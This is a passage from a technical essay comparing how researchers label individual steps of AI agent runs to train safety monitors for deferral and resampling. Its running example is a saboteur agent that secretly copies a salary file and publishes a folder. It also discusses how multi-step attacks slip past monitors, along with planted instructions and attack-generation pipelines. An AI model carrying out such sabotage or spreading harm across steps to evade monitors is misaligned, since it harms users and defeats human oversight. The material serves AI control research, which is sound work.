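A rule tied to the user's goal also works well for sabotage. In the report run, the user wanted only the finance team to see the report, so making the folder public at step 8 violates the goal whatever the folder contains. Copying the salary file at step 5 breaks no explicit instruction, so whether to mark it depends on whether it materially advances a leak, and reasonable labellers could differ. The automated judge that Feng and colleagues use for scoring is narrower. Under its prompt for agents' mistakes, it counts final confirmations such as payments, permanent deletions and high-risk permissions as harmful, and defaults to harmless when the evidence is thin, so it would probably mark only step 8. For harmful requests, the judge uses a different prompt and looks for harmful intent in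 the agent's reasoning, even before the agent reaches a dangerous button. Under that prompt, step 5 would also count if the agent had written down its plan.

In *Agent MechSuits*, annotators give a 1 to "critical execution steps that directly instantiate an attack" and a 0 to steps where the agent refuses. Every step of a benign task also gets a 0. Under a literal reading, no step in the report run gets a 1, because the user's task is benign and the malice comes from the agent. If the labeller treats the leak as the attack, step 8 gets a 1.

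The rule also leaves a gap. The researchers trained their monitor on every step of benign tasks, but only on the critical steps and refusals from malicious tasks. Preparatory steps therefore get no label, so the labeller does not have to judge steps 4 and 5. Routine steps of an attack, such as formatting charts at step 6, are also left out. Since every remaining step from a malicious task is either harmful or a refusal, a monitor could fit the labels by recognising malicious tasks and refusals, without learning which step does the damage. Such a monitor might well flag the chart formatting under deferral.

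Lin and colleagues give each step a hazard label $y_t$ and then take the earliest positive one. Their first hazard step, or first harmful step, is the earliest whose proposed action "would trigger a concrete hazardous outcome or transition if executed":

$$t^{\text{haz}} = \min\{t : y_t = 1\}.$$

The condition "if executed" attaches the harm to the proposal, so an action that a monitor blocks can still be the first harmful step. "Concrete" rules out most preparation. "Transition" is looser, and someone could argue that moving a confidential file into a folder that is about to go out is a hazardous transition. Their own example points the other way, since there it is the public link that turns a series of routine operations into exposure. On that reading the report run has its first harmful step at step 8. (They also train on a softer target that gives partial weight to the steps before it.)

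### Rules that depend on the rest of the run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset and the counterfactual test behind its labels. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistaken action at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct as well. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success, and where several mistakes pass the test, the label goes to the earliest:

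$$\Delta_t(\tau) = 1 \iff Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0, \qquad t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_t(\tau)=1\}.$$

The report run needs a different $Z$. The finance team got its report, so the task succeeded and no step can be decisive for its failure. If we set $Z=1$ when the salaries become public, step 5 passes the test, because publishing the folder would have exposed only the report if the agent had left the salary file where it was. Step 8 passes too, but it comes later.

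The wording causes a difficulty at step 4, where the agent opens a salary file that the report doesn't need. If every later action becomes correct, fixing the first mistake in a run leaves no mistakes, so the first mistake is always decisive, however trivial, as long as the task was achievable. Opening the file could be that mistake. If the later actions stay as recorded, step 4 is not decisive, because the agent still copies the file at step 5. Zhang and colleagues say their annotators picked out the most severe mistakes, which is closer to what a reader would expect but is not what the formula selects.

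Gu and colleagues mark a stretch of the run and record three points in it. The signal $s$ is the first step where someone who has read only the prefix could notice the risk. The boundary $b$ is "the step whose execution violates the policy". The last preventable step $h$ is "the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm". These satisfy $s \le b \le h$, and intervention is warranted on the steps

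$$d_t = \mathbf{1}[\,s \le t \le h\,].$$

Before $s$, the monitor should let the agent continue. From $s$ until just before $b$, it should ask for clarification, and from $b$ to $h$, it should stop the agent.

Under their instruction to the labelling model, an action can cross the boundary by materially enabling the harm, but gathering information does not cross it merely because something bad follows. In the report run, this puts the boundary at step 5 and the last preventable step at step 8. The signal is probably step 4, where the agent first shows an interest in data it doesn't need, but they also tell the model to be cautious about early points, so another labeller might put the signal at step 5.

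### When the last preventable step is the first irreversible one

The main text of the paper defines the third point as the latest step at which something is still possible, but the instruction defines it as the agent's first action that makes an irreversible change to the outside world, leaks or delivers harmful content, or "otherwise realizes the harm".

For the report run they coincide, because the monitor judges an action before it executes. A monitor that blocks step 8 prevents the leak, and one that waits for step 9 is too late. The first action that does irreversible harm is thus also the last one worth blocking. (If the monitor could judge an action only after seeing its result, the last useful step would be step 7.)

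This works when a single action causes the harm as soon as it runs. The two definitions come apart in other cases:

- **A failed attempt.** Suppose the agent tries to publish the folder at step 8, gets an error, and succeeds at step 11. The instruction counts attempts even when they fail, so it marks step 8. A monitor could still have prevented the leak at step 11.
- **A delayed effect.** Suppose the agent schedules a job that will publish the folder overnight. No later agent action causes the leak, so a labeller has to mark the scheduling. Yet someone could cancel the job at any time before it runs.
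- **Two separate harms.** Suppose the agent leaks the salaries at step 8 and a customer list at step 12. The instruction marks step 8. Blocking step 12 would still save the customer list.

The last case matters for deferral because Gu and colleagues exclude every step after $h$ from training. That is reasonable for a monitor that stops the run at its first alarm, but a monitor for deferral has to keep working after an alarm, and it would learn nothing from step 12.

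Despite these exceptions, the instruction's version is easier for a monitor to learn. It requires the monitor to assess the current action, such as whether publishing a folder leaks its contents, rather than predict whether a later intervention could still help.

### The report run under all five rules

| Rule | Step 5: copies the salary file | Step 8: makes the folder public | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
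| Violates the goal or materially advances harm (Feng and colleagues) | arguable | marked | none |
| Directly carries out the attack (*Agent MechSuits*) | no label | marked | no labels |
| First harmful step (Lin and colleagues) | not marked | marked | none |
| Decisive step (Zhang and colleagues) | marked | not marked | step 4 instead of 5, if opening the file was a mistake |
| Intervention window (Gu and colleagues) | marked as boundary | marked as last preventable step | step 4 as signal; steps 6 and 7 lie in between |

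The salaries leak only because the agent both copied the file and published the folder, so a rule that labels a single step can mark only one of these actions. The decisive-step rule selects copying the file because it takes the earlier action by definition, while the first-harmful-step rule selects publishing the folder because that completes the harm. Reversibility also favors labeling publication, since anyone could delete the copied file at step 6 or 7 before anyone outside had seen it.

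If the agent had instead emailed the salary file to an outsider at step 5, every rule would mark step 5, although the window might start earlier, and so might the decisive step, if opening the file was a mistake. Feng and colleagues wrote their tasks so that a harmful action shows at a single step. This avoids most disputes over which step to mark, but it also means we can't use their benchmark to test how well the rule settles them. The choice of rule matters most when the harm takes several actions.

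### The hindsight problem

A labeller who has read to the end of a run knows which steps turned out to matter, while a monitor has only the prefix and the proposed action. The labeller can therefore mark a step that no monitor could have identified as suspicious.

Suppose an agent copies a file called "notes" into the report folder, and nothing in the record so far shows what the file contains. Later, someone opens it and finds salaries. A labeller who knows this may then mark the copying step as the sabotage. If 100 runs have the same record up to that step and the file turns out to hold salaries in five of them, a labeller using hindsight would mark the step in those five and leave it unmarked in the other 95. At that step, no monitor can do better than give all 100 runs a score of 0.05, and any threshold low enough to flag the five also flags the rest. A labeller who saw only the record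 up to that step would give it the same label in all 100 runs.

Hindsight therefore turns a step label back into a kind of whole-trajectory label, because training on it teaches how often runs end badly from that step. In the report run, by contrast, the grounds for suspicion at step 5 are already in the prefix, because the agent opened the salary file at step 4 and then copied it under a neutral name.

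The rules differ in how much they depend on what happens later in the run. The decisive step depends on the ending by definition. Suppose two runs are identical through step 5, after which one agent publishes the folder and the other shares it properly. Step 5 is decisive in the first run, but the second has no decisive step. Careful labelling cannot remove this difference, because $Z$ records the outcome. The first harmful step requires only a prediction of what one action would do. The signal is harder to place because the paper's definition requires the risk to be observable from the prefix, while the labelling instruction describes the signal as intent or preparation for a later unsafe action, and preparation is easiest to recognise when the labeller knows what that action was.

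Feng and colleagues deal with hindsight in the opposite way to Gu and colleagues. They rule it out by forbidding the labeller to use future states, future actions or the final outcome. But their labeller doesn't see the past either, apart from the goal and whatever is on the current screen, while their monitor sees the recent history. The labeller can therefore make the reverse error and miss a harmful action that the monitor could have recognised. Suppose the user had asked for a public folder. Publishing it would then match the goal, the screen would show a file with a neutral name, and only steps 4 and 5 would reveal that the file holds salaries. The labeller would mark step 8 as harmless, and that label would train the monitor to ignore evidence it has.

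Gu and colleagues let the labelling model read the complete run, then have a separate model check the label. This second model receives the prefix and the proposed label, but not the labelling model's reasoning or the benchmark's verdict on the run. It can accept, revise or reject the label. Its instructions list typical errors, such as treating a proposed action as already executed or relying on a hypothetical harm. Automatic checks then confirm that every quotation appears in the prefix and that the label doesn't mention future events.

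Reading ahead can help a reader notice evidence they missed the first time, such as the change of file name at step 5, and the check confirms that the evidence was there. But a checker that receives step 5 with the label "unsafe" can infer that something went wrong later, which makes it easier to find grounds for suspicion. Later steps can therefore still influence the verdict even when the explanation doesn't mention them. A stricter test would have the second model label the step from the prefix without seeing the proposed label, and then compare the two labels.

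When a monitor reads the whole prefix, it makes sense to base the label on all of it and nothing else. Labelers can use the trajectory's ending to decide which steps to examine, but should not treat it as evidence for the label.

### A label for deferral

The decisive step is a misleading guide to deferral when the agent is a saboteur, although both involve replacing one action and checking whether the outcome changes. In the counterfactual test, every later action is correct, but in deferral the trusted model takes one turn and then the same agent continues. If the trusted model replaces the step that copied the salary file, a saboteur can still copy it at step 6, whereas an agent that copied it by mistake may well not do so again.

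The earliest step is also a weak guide to where deferral helps most. With the invented numbers from before, deferral lowers the risk by 0.6 at step 5 and by 0.9 at step 8. The reduction is smaller at step 5 because the harm was not yet certain. Waiting doesn't make the run safer, since the final risk is 0.1 either way. The agent publishes the folder in only two-thirds of runs that reach step 8, so deferring at step 5 is unnecessary in the remaining third. Deferring at step 5 would also affect honest runs, where agents routinely copy files and seldom publish a folder against the user's wishes.

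The first harmful step is therefore the better label for deferral. It also works when the agent tries again. If the trusted model replaces step 8 and the agent then publishes the folder at step 9, no earlier step has caused harm, so step 9 becomes the first harmful step and gets the label.

The main objection is that this label gives the monitor only one chance at each attempt. If the monitor catches step 8 four times in five, the overall risk, counted from step 5, is 0.22:

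$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.1 = 0.22.$$

If it also has a 50% chance of deferring step 5, the risk falls to 0.16. That reduction is worthwhile if deferrals have little downside, but not if every copied file in an honest run looks equally suspicious. A designer who wants such a backup could train a separate score on the boundary and give it a stricter threshold.

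Training a deferral monitor on the whole intervention window would be a mistake, because deferral doesn't help at three of the window's five steps in the report run (steps 4, 6 and 7). If the monitor scores the whole window highly and may defer only once, it will defer at step 4, and the agent will still copy the file and publish the folder. Gu and colleagues built the window for a monitor that asks the user or stops the run, and it suits that purpose. Developers can still use the data for deferral if they train on $h$ alone, which is a good reason to store the three points separately.

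The rule in *Agent MechSuits* marks the same step as the first-harmful-step definition when an attack has one critical action. When an attack has several, the rule also marks later steps, and those marks are useful only if each action adds harm. For example, deferring the transfer of a tenth confidential file still protects that file, but deferring a second announcement of an already public leak protects nothing.

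### A label for resampling

For resampling, a label has to apply to actions that the agent proposed but never executed. These actions have no outcome, so a rule that depends on the outcome can't label them without running the agent onward from each one. The counterfactual test also can't distinguish actions that someone can still undo from safe ones. If every later action is correct, copying the salary file at step 5 does no harm, because a corrected agent would never publish the folder.

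Feng and colleagues' rule applies directly to proposals. Before step 8, a labeller can judge whether each candidate would violate the user's goal or advance a harm. Making the folder public gets a 1, while sharing it with the finance group and asking the user both get a 0. Feng and colleagues give the example of a screen with "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" buttons, where the correct label depends on the button chosen, even though everything else is the same.

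Lin and colleagues' hazard label can do the same at step 8 if the labeller judges what each candidate would do if executed, instead of searching for the earliest step. At step 5, though, copying the salary file and copying the revenue figures both get a 0 because neither leaks anything yet, so the label gives resampling no basis for choosing between them. Their values of $H$ could be as far apart as 0.7 and 0.1. Material progress towards harm does separate them, so the rule of Feng and colleagues is the better label for resampling, once it is changed to let the labeller read the whole prefix. Even then, a yes-or-no label can't rank two harmful candidates, such as letting strangers read a folder and letting them edit it too.

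Using this label for deferral would mostly cause extra deferrals, at steps like step 5. Using the first harmful step for resampling would mostly produce ties before the harm is near. Both problems are tolerable, but using the intervention window for resampling is much worse, because inside the window the label depends on how far the run has gone and not on what the agent proposes. At step 6, an action that formats charts gets an intervention label, and any other way of formatting them would get the same one. A monitor trained on these labels can learn to score the prefix alone, and its scores then can't guide resampling.

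A good label can't help if the monitor doesn't see the action. The monitor in *Agent MechSuits* reads the agent's internal state just before it produces its next action. The researchers switched off random sampling, so each prefix in that data led to one fixed action, and a label on the action was in effect a label on the prefix. Under resampling, that monitor would give all the candidates the same score because they share a prefix.

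## Attacks spread over several steps

The report run is a small example of an attack spread over several steps, since the leak required both the copying at step 5 and the publishing at step 8. Before marking more than one step, a labeller has to work out how the actions combine, because that determines what changing one of them would achieve.

### Needed, interchangeable and preparatory steps

A step is needed if the harm cannot happen without it. Steps 5 and 8 are both needed.

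Steps are interchangeable if the attack needs only one of them and it doesn't matter which. Suppose the agent also creates a public link to the folder at step 9, so outsiders could reach the salaries even if the folder had stayed private at step 8. Steps 8 and 9 are then interchangeable, and step 5 is still needed.

A preparatory step makes the harm easier or more likely, but the harm can happen without it. Opening the salary file at step 4 is preparatory, since an agent can copy a file without opening it.

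The counterfactual test of Zhang and colleagues treats these cases very differently. In its simplest version, the labeller changes one action to a harmless one, leaves the others as recorded, and checks whether the harm disappears. With needed steps it does, so the test marks both 5 and 8. With interchangeable steps it doesn't. If the labeller changes step 8, the link at step 9 still exposes the folder, and if the labeller changes step 9, the folder is already public. The test marks neither. In this run it at least marks step 5, but if the agent had simply emailed the salary file to two outsiders, the test would mark no step at all in a run that plainly did harm. (Some methods of generating attack data discard any run in which they can't find one harmful step.)

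Step 8 does pass under the published formula. That formula also corrects every later action, so it removes the link at step 9. Deferring at step 8 wouldn't remove the link.

The simple version doesn't mark preparatory steps, because the recorded copy command works whether or not the agent has opened the file. This can understate a step's contribution. An early action may contribute by changing the environment or by giving the agent information it then acts on, and holding the later actions fixed misses the second effect. If the agent learned only at step 4 that the file held salaries, it might never have copied the file without that step. Checking this requires replay, which means running the agent onward from the changed step, usually several times because its actions are random, and that takes a lot of compute.

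Whether a step is needed or only preparatory can depend on small technical details. *Agent MechSuits* gives the example of an agent that creates an empty script or changes its permissions, and later writes a harmful payload into it or sets it to run automatically. If the command that writes the payload would have created the file anyway, creating it earlier was only preparatory. Changing the permissions was needed if the system runs the script directly, but not if the agent passes it to an interpreter.

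### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. To apply it here, replace all the candidate steps with harmless actions and then restore the recorded ones, one at a time, in some order. At some point the harm appears, and the step just restored gets all the credit for that order. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With $n$ steps,

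$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of steps restored before step $i$, and $v$ is 1 if the harm happens with that set restored and 0 if it doesn't.

When steps 5 and 8 are both needed, there are two orders, and whichever step comes second completes the harm. Each gets 1/2. When the link at step 9 would also do, there are six orders:

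| Order in which the steps return | Step that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| 5, 8, 9 | 8 |
| 5, 9, 8 | 9 |
| 8, 5, 9 | 5 |
| 8, 9, 5 | 5 |
| 9, 5, 8 | 5 |
| 9, 8, 5 | 5 |

Step 5 completes the harm in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3, and steps 8 and 9 get 1/6 each. Opening the file at step 4 gets 0, though the same reservation applies about what the agent learned from it.

These shares have some appeal as labels because they always add up to 1 when the full run does harm and the fully replaced one doesn't, and they give interchangeable steps some credit where the counterfactual test gives none. But a run of 24 steps has about 16.8 million possible sets of restored steps, so a labeller would have to sample the orders or limit the calculation to a few candidates.

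### What replacing one action achieves

The shares are a misleading guide to deferral, though. In a five-step attack, each step gets 1/5 whether all five are needed or they are interchangeable. Replacing one action prevents the harm if all five are needed (unless the agent tries again), but achieves nothing if they are interchangeable.

The same monitor can therefore do very well on one kind of spread attack and badly on another. Suppose it flags each harmful action independently with probability 0.8, deferral always replaces each flagged action with a harmless one, and the agent never retries.

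| Steps in the attack | Chance of harm if all are needed | Chance of harm if they are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |

With needed steps the monitor has to catch only one of them, and with interchangeable steps it has to catch them all.

The simple rule for using a deferral budget, deferring the steps where one replacement lowers the risk most, also fails when steps are interchangeable. If the link at step 9 is certain to follow, replacing step 8 alone doesn't lower the risk, so the rule wouldn't defer step 8, even though replacing both steps prevents the leak. If only one deferral is available, it is best used at step 5. Resampling has the same limit, since a harmless folder setting at step 8 doesn't stop the agent from creating the link at step 9.

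A rule that marks only the earliest harmful step as positive marks step 8 but not step 9. But if deferral replaces step 8, the monitor has to judge the link in step 9 while the folder is still private, and the recorded run doesn't contain that situation. Marking step 9 as well would help, because the link would expose the salaries even if no earlier step had.

### Marking several steps

The most direct way to label an attack spread over several steps is to mark a set of steps. *Agent MechSuits* marks every step that carries out the attack, and its human reviewers look specifically for risk spread over generated scripts, configuration files and later commands that activate them. In the test data for one of its agents, 241 of 469 steps are labeled harmful.

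A plain list doesn't record how the steps combine. The list {5, 8, 9} would look the same if the attack needed all three steps, any one of them, or step 5 and either 8 or 9. If the label records that last relation, a reader can see that a monitor could stop the leak by changing step 5, or by changing both 8 and 9. Storing the relation takes hardly any extra space, and a careful labeller has to work it out anyway.

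Marking more steps causes more false alarms, because early steps of an attack often look like ordinary work. In an invented example, ten of 10,000 runs are attacks like the original report run. In 20 honest runs the agent publishes a folder for a good reason, and in 500 it copies a confidential file for a good reason. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of all publishing, hostile or honest, prevents 8 attacks and causes 16 needless deferrals. If it also flags 80 per cent of all copying, it prevents 9.6 attacks and causes 416 needless deferrals, which is 250 more needless deferrals for each additional attack prevented. That number falls if the prefix helps the monitor distinguish hostile copying from honest copying.

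*Agent MechSuits* provides some evidence on real commands from its audit of AGrail, a monitor that writes safety checks using a memory of earlier ones. AGrail's false alarms included 15 on harmless analysis of logs and errors, 15 on listing or counting files, and 13 on deletions that the task had called for, with some overlap between the groups. An attacker's preparation would include the same kinds of action. The audit also describes two attacks that AGrail missed, both of which spread the harm over writing code, setting it up and activating it later. So a monitor can raise false alarms on steps that look like preparation and still miss an attack spread over several steps.

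Even with narrow labels, agents running with the paper's own monitor and steering method completed 93.4 per cent of the harmless tasks they had completed without them. The 6.6-point loss includes both false alarms and any damage done by the steering.

An interval marks every step from the first contributing step to the last, which avoids the question of how those steps combine. The intervention window of Gu and colleagues is one example. The further apart the contributing steps are, the more ordinary steps an interval labels as positive examples. An interval from step 5 to step 8 includes two ordinary steps. If the agent had waited until step 45 to publish the folder, the interval would include 39.

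### Look-ahead labels

A look-ahead label marks a step because something harmful happens soon after it. If $y_t$ is 1 when step $t$ is harmful, then a label that looks $H$ steps ahead is

$$\tilde y_t = \max_{1 \le h \le H} \, y_{t+h}.$$

With step 8 as the only harmful step and $H=1$, the label marks step 7, where the agent checks the totals. With $H=3$, it marks steps 5, 6 and 7. These include the copying only because it is within three steps of the leak, and the chart formatting gets the same mark.

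*Agent MechSuits* tests labels of this kind with $H=1$. Its monitor is a linear classifier on the agent's internal activations, trained only on labels for the current step. It flagged 12 of 13 steps that came just before a harmful one with an agent built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 of 31 with one built on Qwen-2.5-7B. Over five training runs, the averages were 96.9 and 89.7 per cent.

The paper's main text calls these results accuracy, but every step in both test sets precedes harm. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100 per cent, and the results give no false-alarm rate. The paper's monitor doesn't flag everything, since it made few mistakes on steps from harmless tasks. But it may have learned only to recognise malicious tasks, which its training labels allow. It would then flag most steps in those tasks, including the one before the harm. A fair test would add steps that come from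 malicious tasks but don't precede harm.

The LLaMA test data have 241 harmful steps, compared with those 13 look-ahead steps. The researchers explain that small models plan poorly and often try to carry out a whole attack with one command, then spend the following steps repairing it. Runs by such agents contain few attacks with a long harmless-looking build-up, so they provide little evidence of how well a monitor would handle one.

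### Targets that decay with distance

Lin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no look-ahead label with a number that shrinks as the harm gets further away. With $t^{\text{haz}}$ as the first harmful step, their target is

$$y^{\text{pre}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t = 1,\\ e^{-(t^{\text{haz}}-t-1)/\rho} & \text{if } 1 \le t^{\text{haz}}-t \le K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is how many steps back the target reaches and $\rho$ sets how slowly it decays. With $\rho=2$ and $K=3$, the targets one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. They tried $\rho=1$ and $\rho=1.5$ and chose 1.5 with $K=3$, which gives targets of 1, 0.51 and 0.26.

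The table compares this with the other answers for the original report run, where only step 8 makes anything public.

| Step | Set of needed steps | Interval | Look-ahead, $H=3$ | Decaying target, $\rho=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: opens the salary file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 6: formats the charts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 7: checks the totals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8: makes the folder public | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

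Because of the −1 in the exponent, the step just before the harm has the same target as the harm. Checking the totals gets 1 and copying the salary file gets 0.37, although only the copying contributed to the leak. One more ordinary step in between would have reduced the target for copying to zero. The decaying target measures how close a step is to the harm, so it doesn't help with spread attacks whose parts are far apart.

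It still makes sense for the monitor that Lin and colleagues built, which holds up the run when risk accumulates. A monitor trained on these targets learns their average across runs that look the same so far. If seven in ten runs leak the salaries two steps after the agent formats charts in a folder with a salary file, the score for that step tends towards 0.7 × 0.61, or 0.43. Formatting charts elsewhere gets a score near zero. So the positive targets on ordinary steps needn't cause many false alarms on ordinary work, as long as the prefixes differ.

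On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data, Lin and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the safe runs, which is consistent with one false alarm in 27 runs. With the same thresholds, it wrongly flagged 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 per cent of the safe runs on three other benchmarks. In a live test on 52 harmless tasks, the agent completed 49 without the monitor and 47 with it.

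These figures cover the whole monitor, which also has a score for immediate hazards. Removing the score trained on decaying targets raised false alarms on one benchmark from 9.8 to 24.9 per cent of safe runs, but it also raised the share of unsafe runs caught from 77.2 to 83.4 per cent. A looser threshold would have had both effects, so these results don't establish that decaying targets reduce false alarms. Comparing the monitor with and without that score at equal false-alarm rates would show whether the score helps.

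The timing results are harder to apply to deferral. On SafetyDrift the monitor intervened in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, each time before the first harmful step, and by 3.6 steps on average. Since $K$ was 3, some of those alarms must have come at steps whose target was zero. An early alarm helps only if the harm depended on the action that deferral replaces, and the benchmark doesn't record whether it did.

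The hardest spread attacks may also be missing from timing results of this kind. Under the labelling guide, the step to mark is the earliest action that "independently crosses the safety boundary" on the evidence available. Publishing the folder would qualify, given what the record shows about its contents. If the harm builds up with no clear crossing point, the run keeps its label but is left out of the timing results.

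### The case for labelling complete runs

An alternative to these compromises is not to label steps at all. *BraveGuard* takes this approach for agents that operate a computer, because an action's safety can depend on what came before and after it. For example, leaking data can look like inspecting a configuration, debugging or installing a dependency.

To build the training data, the researchers drew up 28 risk categories from a survey of 110 papers and generated 7,308 tasks, each of which divides a harmful goal into two to five steps that look plausible on their own. They ran such tasks with an agent called OpenClaw and labelled each completed run safe or unsafe, with a written reason citing the commands, file changes or links between steps that justify the verdict. The monitors were trained only on the safe-or-unsafe labels, although the written reasons would be a good starting point for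 step labels.

On AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by such agents, three monitors trained in this way averaged 82.4 per cent accuracy, while seven existing ones averaged 38.8 per cent. The existing monitors' average was low partly because some were content filters that flagged almost nothing. The two designed for agent runs reached about 65 per cent. The published figures imply that 195 of the 263 test runs were unsafe, so flagging every run would have been 74 per cent accurate. They also imply that the most accurate of the three new monitors wrongly flagged 26 of the 68 safe runs, or 38 per cent. The rate could be much lower on ordinary office work, since these safe runs come from a benchmark of harmful behaviour, but it is high for a monitor whose labels are supposed to benefit from the full context. On ATBench, which records runs in a different format, one of the new monitors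 reached 86.4 per cent accuracy, close to the best of the specialised ones.

Training on agent runs clearly helps, but these experiments don't show whether labelling each run as a whole does, because no monitor was trained on step labels for the same runs. The variety of the runs mattered a great deal. With the same base model and kind of label, accuracy rose from 58.3 per cent when the tasks came from a fixed list of risks to 83.7 per cent with the full method. The monitors were also weaker on data leaks and on bypassing compliance rules. The researchers suggest that these depend more on subtle links between steps, which is the kind of case that motivated labelling complete runs.

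An action's safety depends on earlier steps, but a step label can account for them if the labeller and the monitor both read the whole prefix. Its dependence on later steps is a stronger reason to wait until the end of the run before labelling. But deferral and resampling require choosing an action during the run, so a verdict on the finished run comes too late. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about supervising agents in general, since by the time an action has run it may have deleted files or leaked data.

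### Judging from part of a run

Xiong and colleagues try to predict the missing context. Their monitor reads the prefix, writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next, and judges the run from both. GPT-5.5 labelled 75,180 prefixes for training: 34,100 as safe, 18,665 as unsafe because they already gave enough evidence that harm would follow, and 22,415 as potentially unsafe because they showed some risk but no explicit harmful intent. Only an unsafe verdict blocks the agent. The potentially unsafe label suits preparatory steps, because the monitor can learn that they carry some risk without blocking the agent at each one.

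The experiments give a rough estimate of how much it helps to know the later steps. On average across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 12.3 per cent of the time without a predicted summary of those steps, 7.2 per cent with one, and 5.2 per cent with a summary of the true continuation, which no real monitor could have. On these benchmarks, the prediction therefore provided most of the benefit of knowing the true continuation.

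Xiong and colleagues also limited how much of each run the monitor could see. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. AgentDojo contains instructions planted by outsiders, AgentLAB has long attacks that adapt to the agent, and LPS-Bench has plans whose harm often appears late.

| Part of the run visible | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
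| No monitor | 16.6 | 28.8 | 84.2 | 43.2 |
| First 25 per cent | 14.1 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 28.0 |
| First 50 per cent | 7.2 | 17.3 | 27.9 | 17.5 |
| First 75 per cent | 6.2 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| All | 5.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

A monitor given the first quarter of the run prevented about a third of the attacks that succeeded without one, a monitor given the first half prevented about 60 per cent, and a monitor given the complete run prevented 83 per cent. False alarms from early judgement seem to have had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. The agent completed 68 per cent of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks without a monitor and between 63 and 68 per cent with one, with no steady trend as the monitor was given more of the run.

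It would be tempting to read the table as a measure of how evidence builds up, but a monitor that sees more of a run also makes more judgements and has more chances to block something. The figures don't separate the two effects. Nor does a longer view help every monitor. With the content filter Qwen3Guard, 33 per cent of the attacks on LPS-Bench succeeded when it saw the first quarter and 50 per cent when it saw everything. (Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so some of this may be noise.)

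These results come from blocking the agent, so they don't carry over to deferral, where an early alarm would stop the attack only if it fell on a step the attack requires. The labels from Xiong and colleagues wouldn't help resampling either, because they apply to the prefix up to a decision, not to the action proposed at that point.

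## Generating trajectories whose harmful step is known in advance

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that labeling steps in finished runs takes a lot of work and the labels are often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step may require expertise in the task. Researchers can avoid most of this work by planting the harmful action themselves. The generator picks the step before producing the run and stores its number with the run. Researchers instead have to make the runs realistic and check that the planted action had the intended effect.

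### How StepGen builds a group of runs

Zheng and colleagues built a generator called StepGen to train their monitor, StepGuard. One language model, GLM-5.1, does most of the work.

1. The generator samples a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a type of harm, and skips combinations that don't fit together. It also samples 8 to 15 tools from a pool of about 9,200.
2. The model drafts a scenario in which the risk arises naturally, then turns it into a structured plan. The plan lists every tool call and records whether each parameter comes from the user, an earlier tool result or the system. It must mark exactly one action, called the anchor, as the unsafe decision. If it marks none or several, the model plans again, and after three failures in a row the generator drops the scenario.
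3. The model plays the agent and carries out the plan. Fixed templates supply the results of tools such as calculators, and the model makes up the rest. If the risk comes from the environment, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, the simulator puts it where the agent will see it when it chooses the anchor action.
4. The generator keeps everything before the anchor, and the model writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines the risky action, which usually ends the run. In the other, it notes the risk and carries on with the task in a safer way.
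5. The model writes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools for a legitimate purpose.
6. The model labels each executed action as safe or unsafe and gives its reasons.

Two filters then decide whether to keep the group. A rule-based check covers the format, the origin of the parameters, the placement of any hidden instruction and whether the agent made the planned unsafe call. GLM-5.1 then scores the group from 0 to 3 on each of six criteria, such as whether the anchor is really the unsafe step and whether the tool results are plausible. To pass, a group needs at least 14 of the 18 points and no zeros. Groups that narrowly miss get one more attempt.

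Zheng and colleagues report how many groups they kept from one batch, in which the risk was an instruction hidden in content the agent reads. Of 5,250 groups, 5,048 passed the rules and 1,630 (31 per cent) passed both filters. Across all batches, StepGen retained 10,815 records, of which 2,908 are unsafe.

The filters are necessary because the model may not follow the plan. A model told to do something unsafe at step 6 may write a harmless action there, or may do something unsafe earlier, at step 4. The plan also specifies only where the first unsafe decision falls, so the labels on the steps after the anchor are ordinary model judgements.

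### Two actions after one prefix

The report run shows why such groups are useful. Suppose a note in the finance folder tells the agent to make the report folder public. A StepGen group with its anchor at step 8 might look like this:

| Run | What came before | Action to judge | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | steps 1 to 7 of the report run | makes the folder public | harmful |
| Refusal | the same steps | declines to make the folder public | harmless |
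| Safe alternative | the same steps | points out the risk and shares the folder with the finance team | harmless |
| Same tools, different task | preparing a press kit for publication | makes the folder public, as the user asked | harmless |

A monitor that scores only the prefix has to give the first three actions the same score. The best it can do is 1/3, which leaves an average log loss of

$$-\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13-\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23\approx 0.64$$

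however long it trains, whereas on ordinary attack data it could bring its loss close to zero. The first three rows therefore force the monitor to compare actions at the same prefix, as resampling does when the agent proposes several ways to share the folder.

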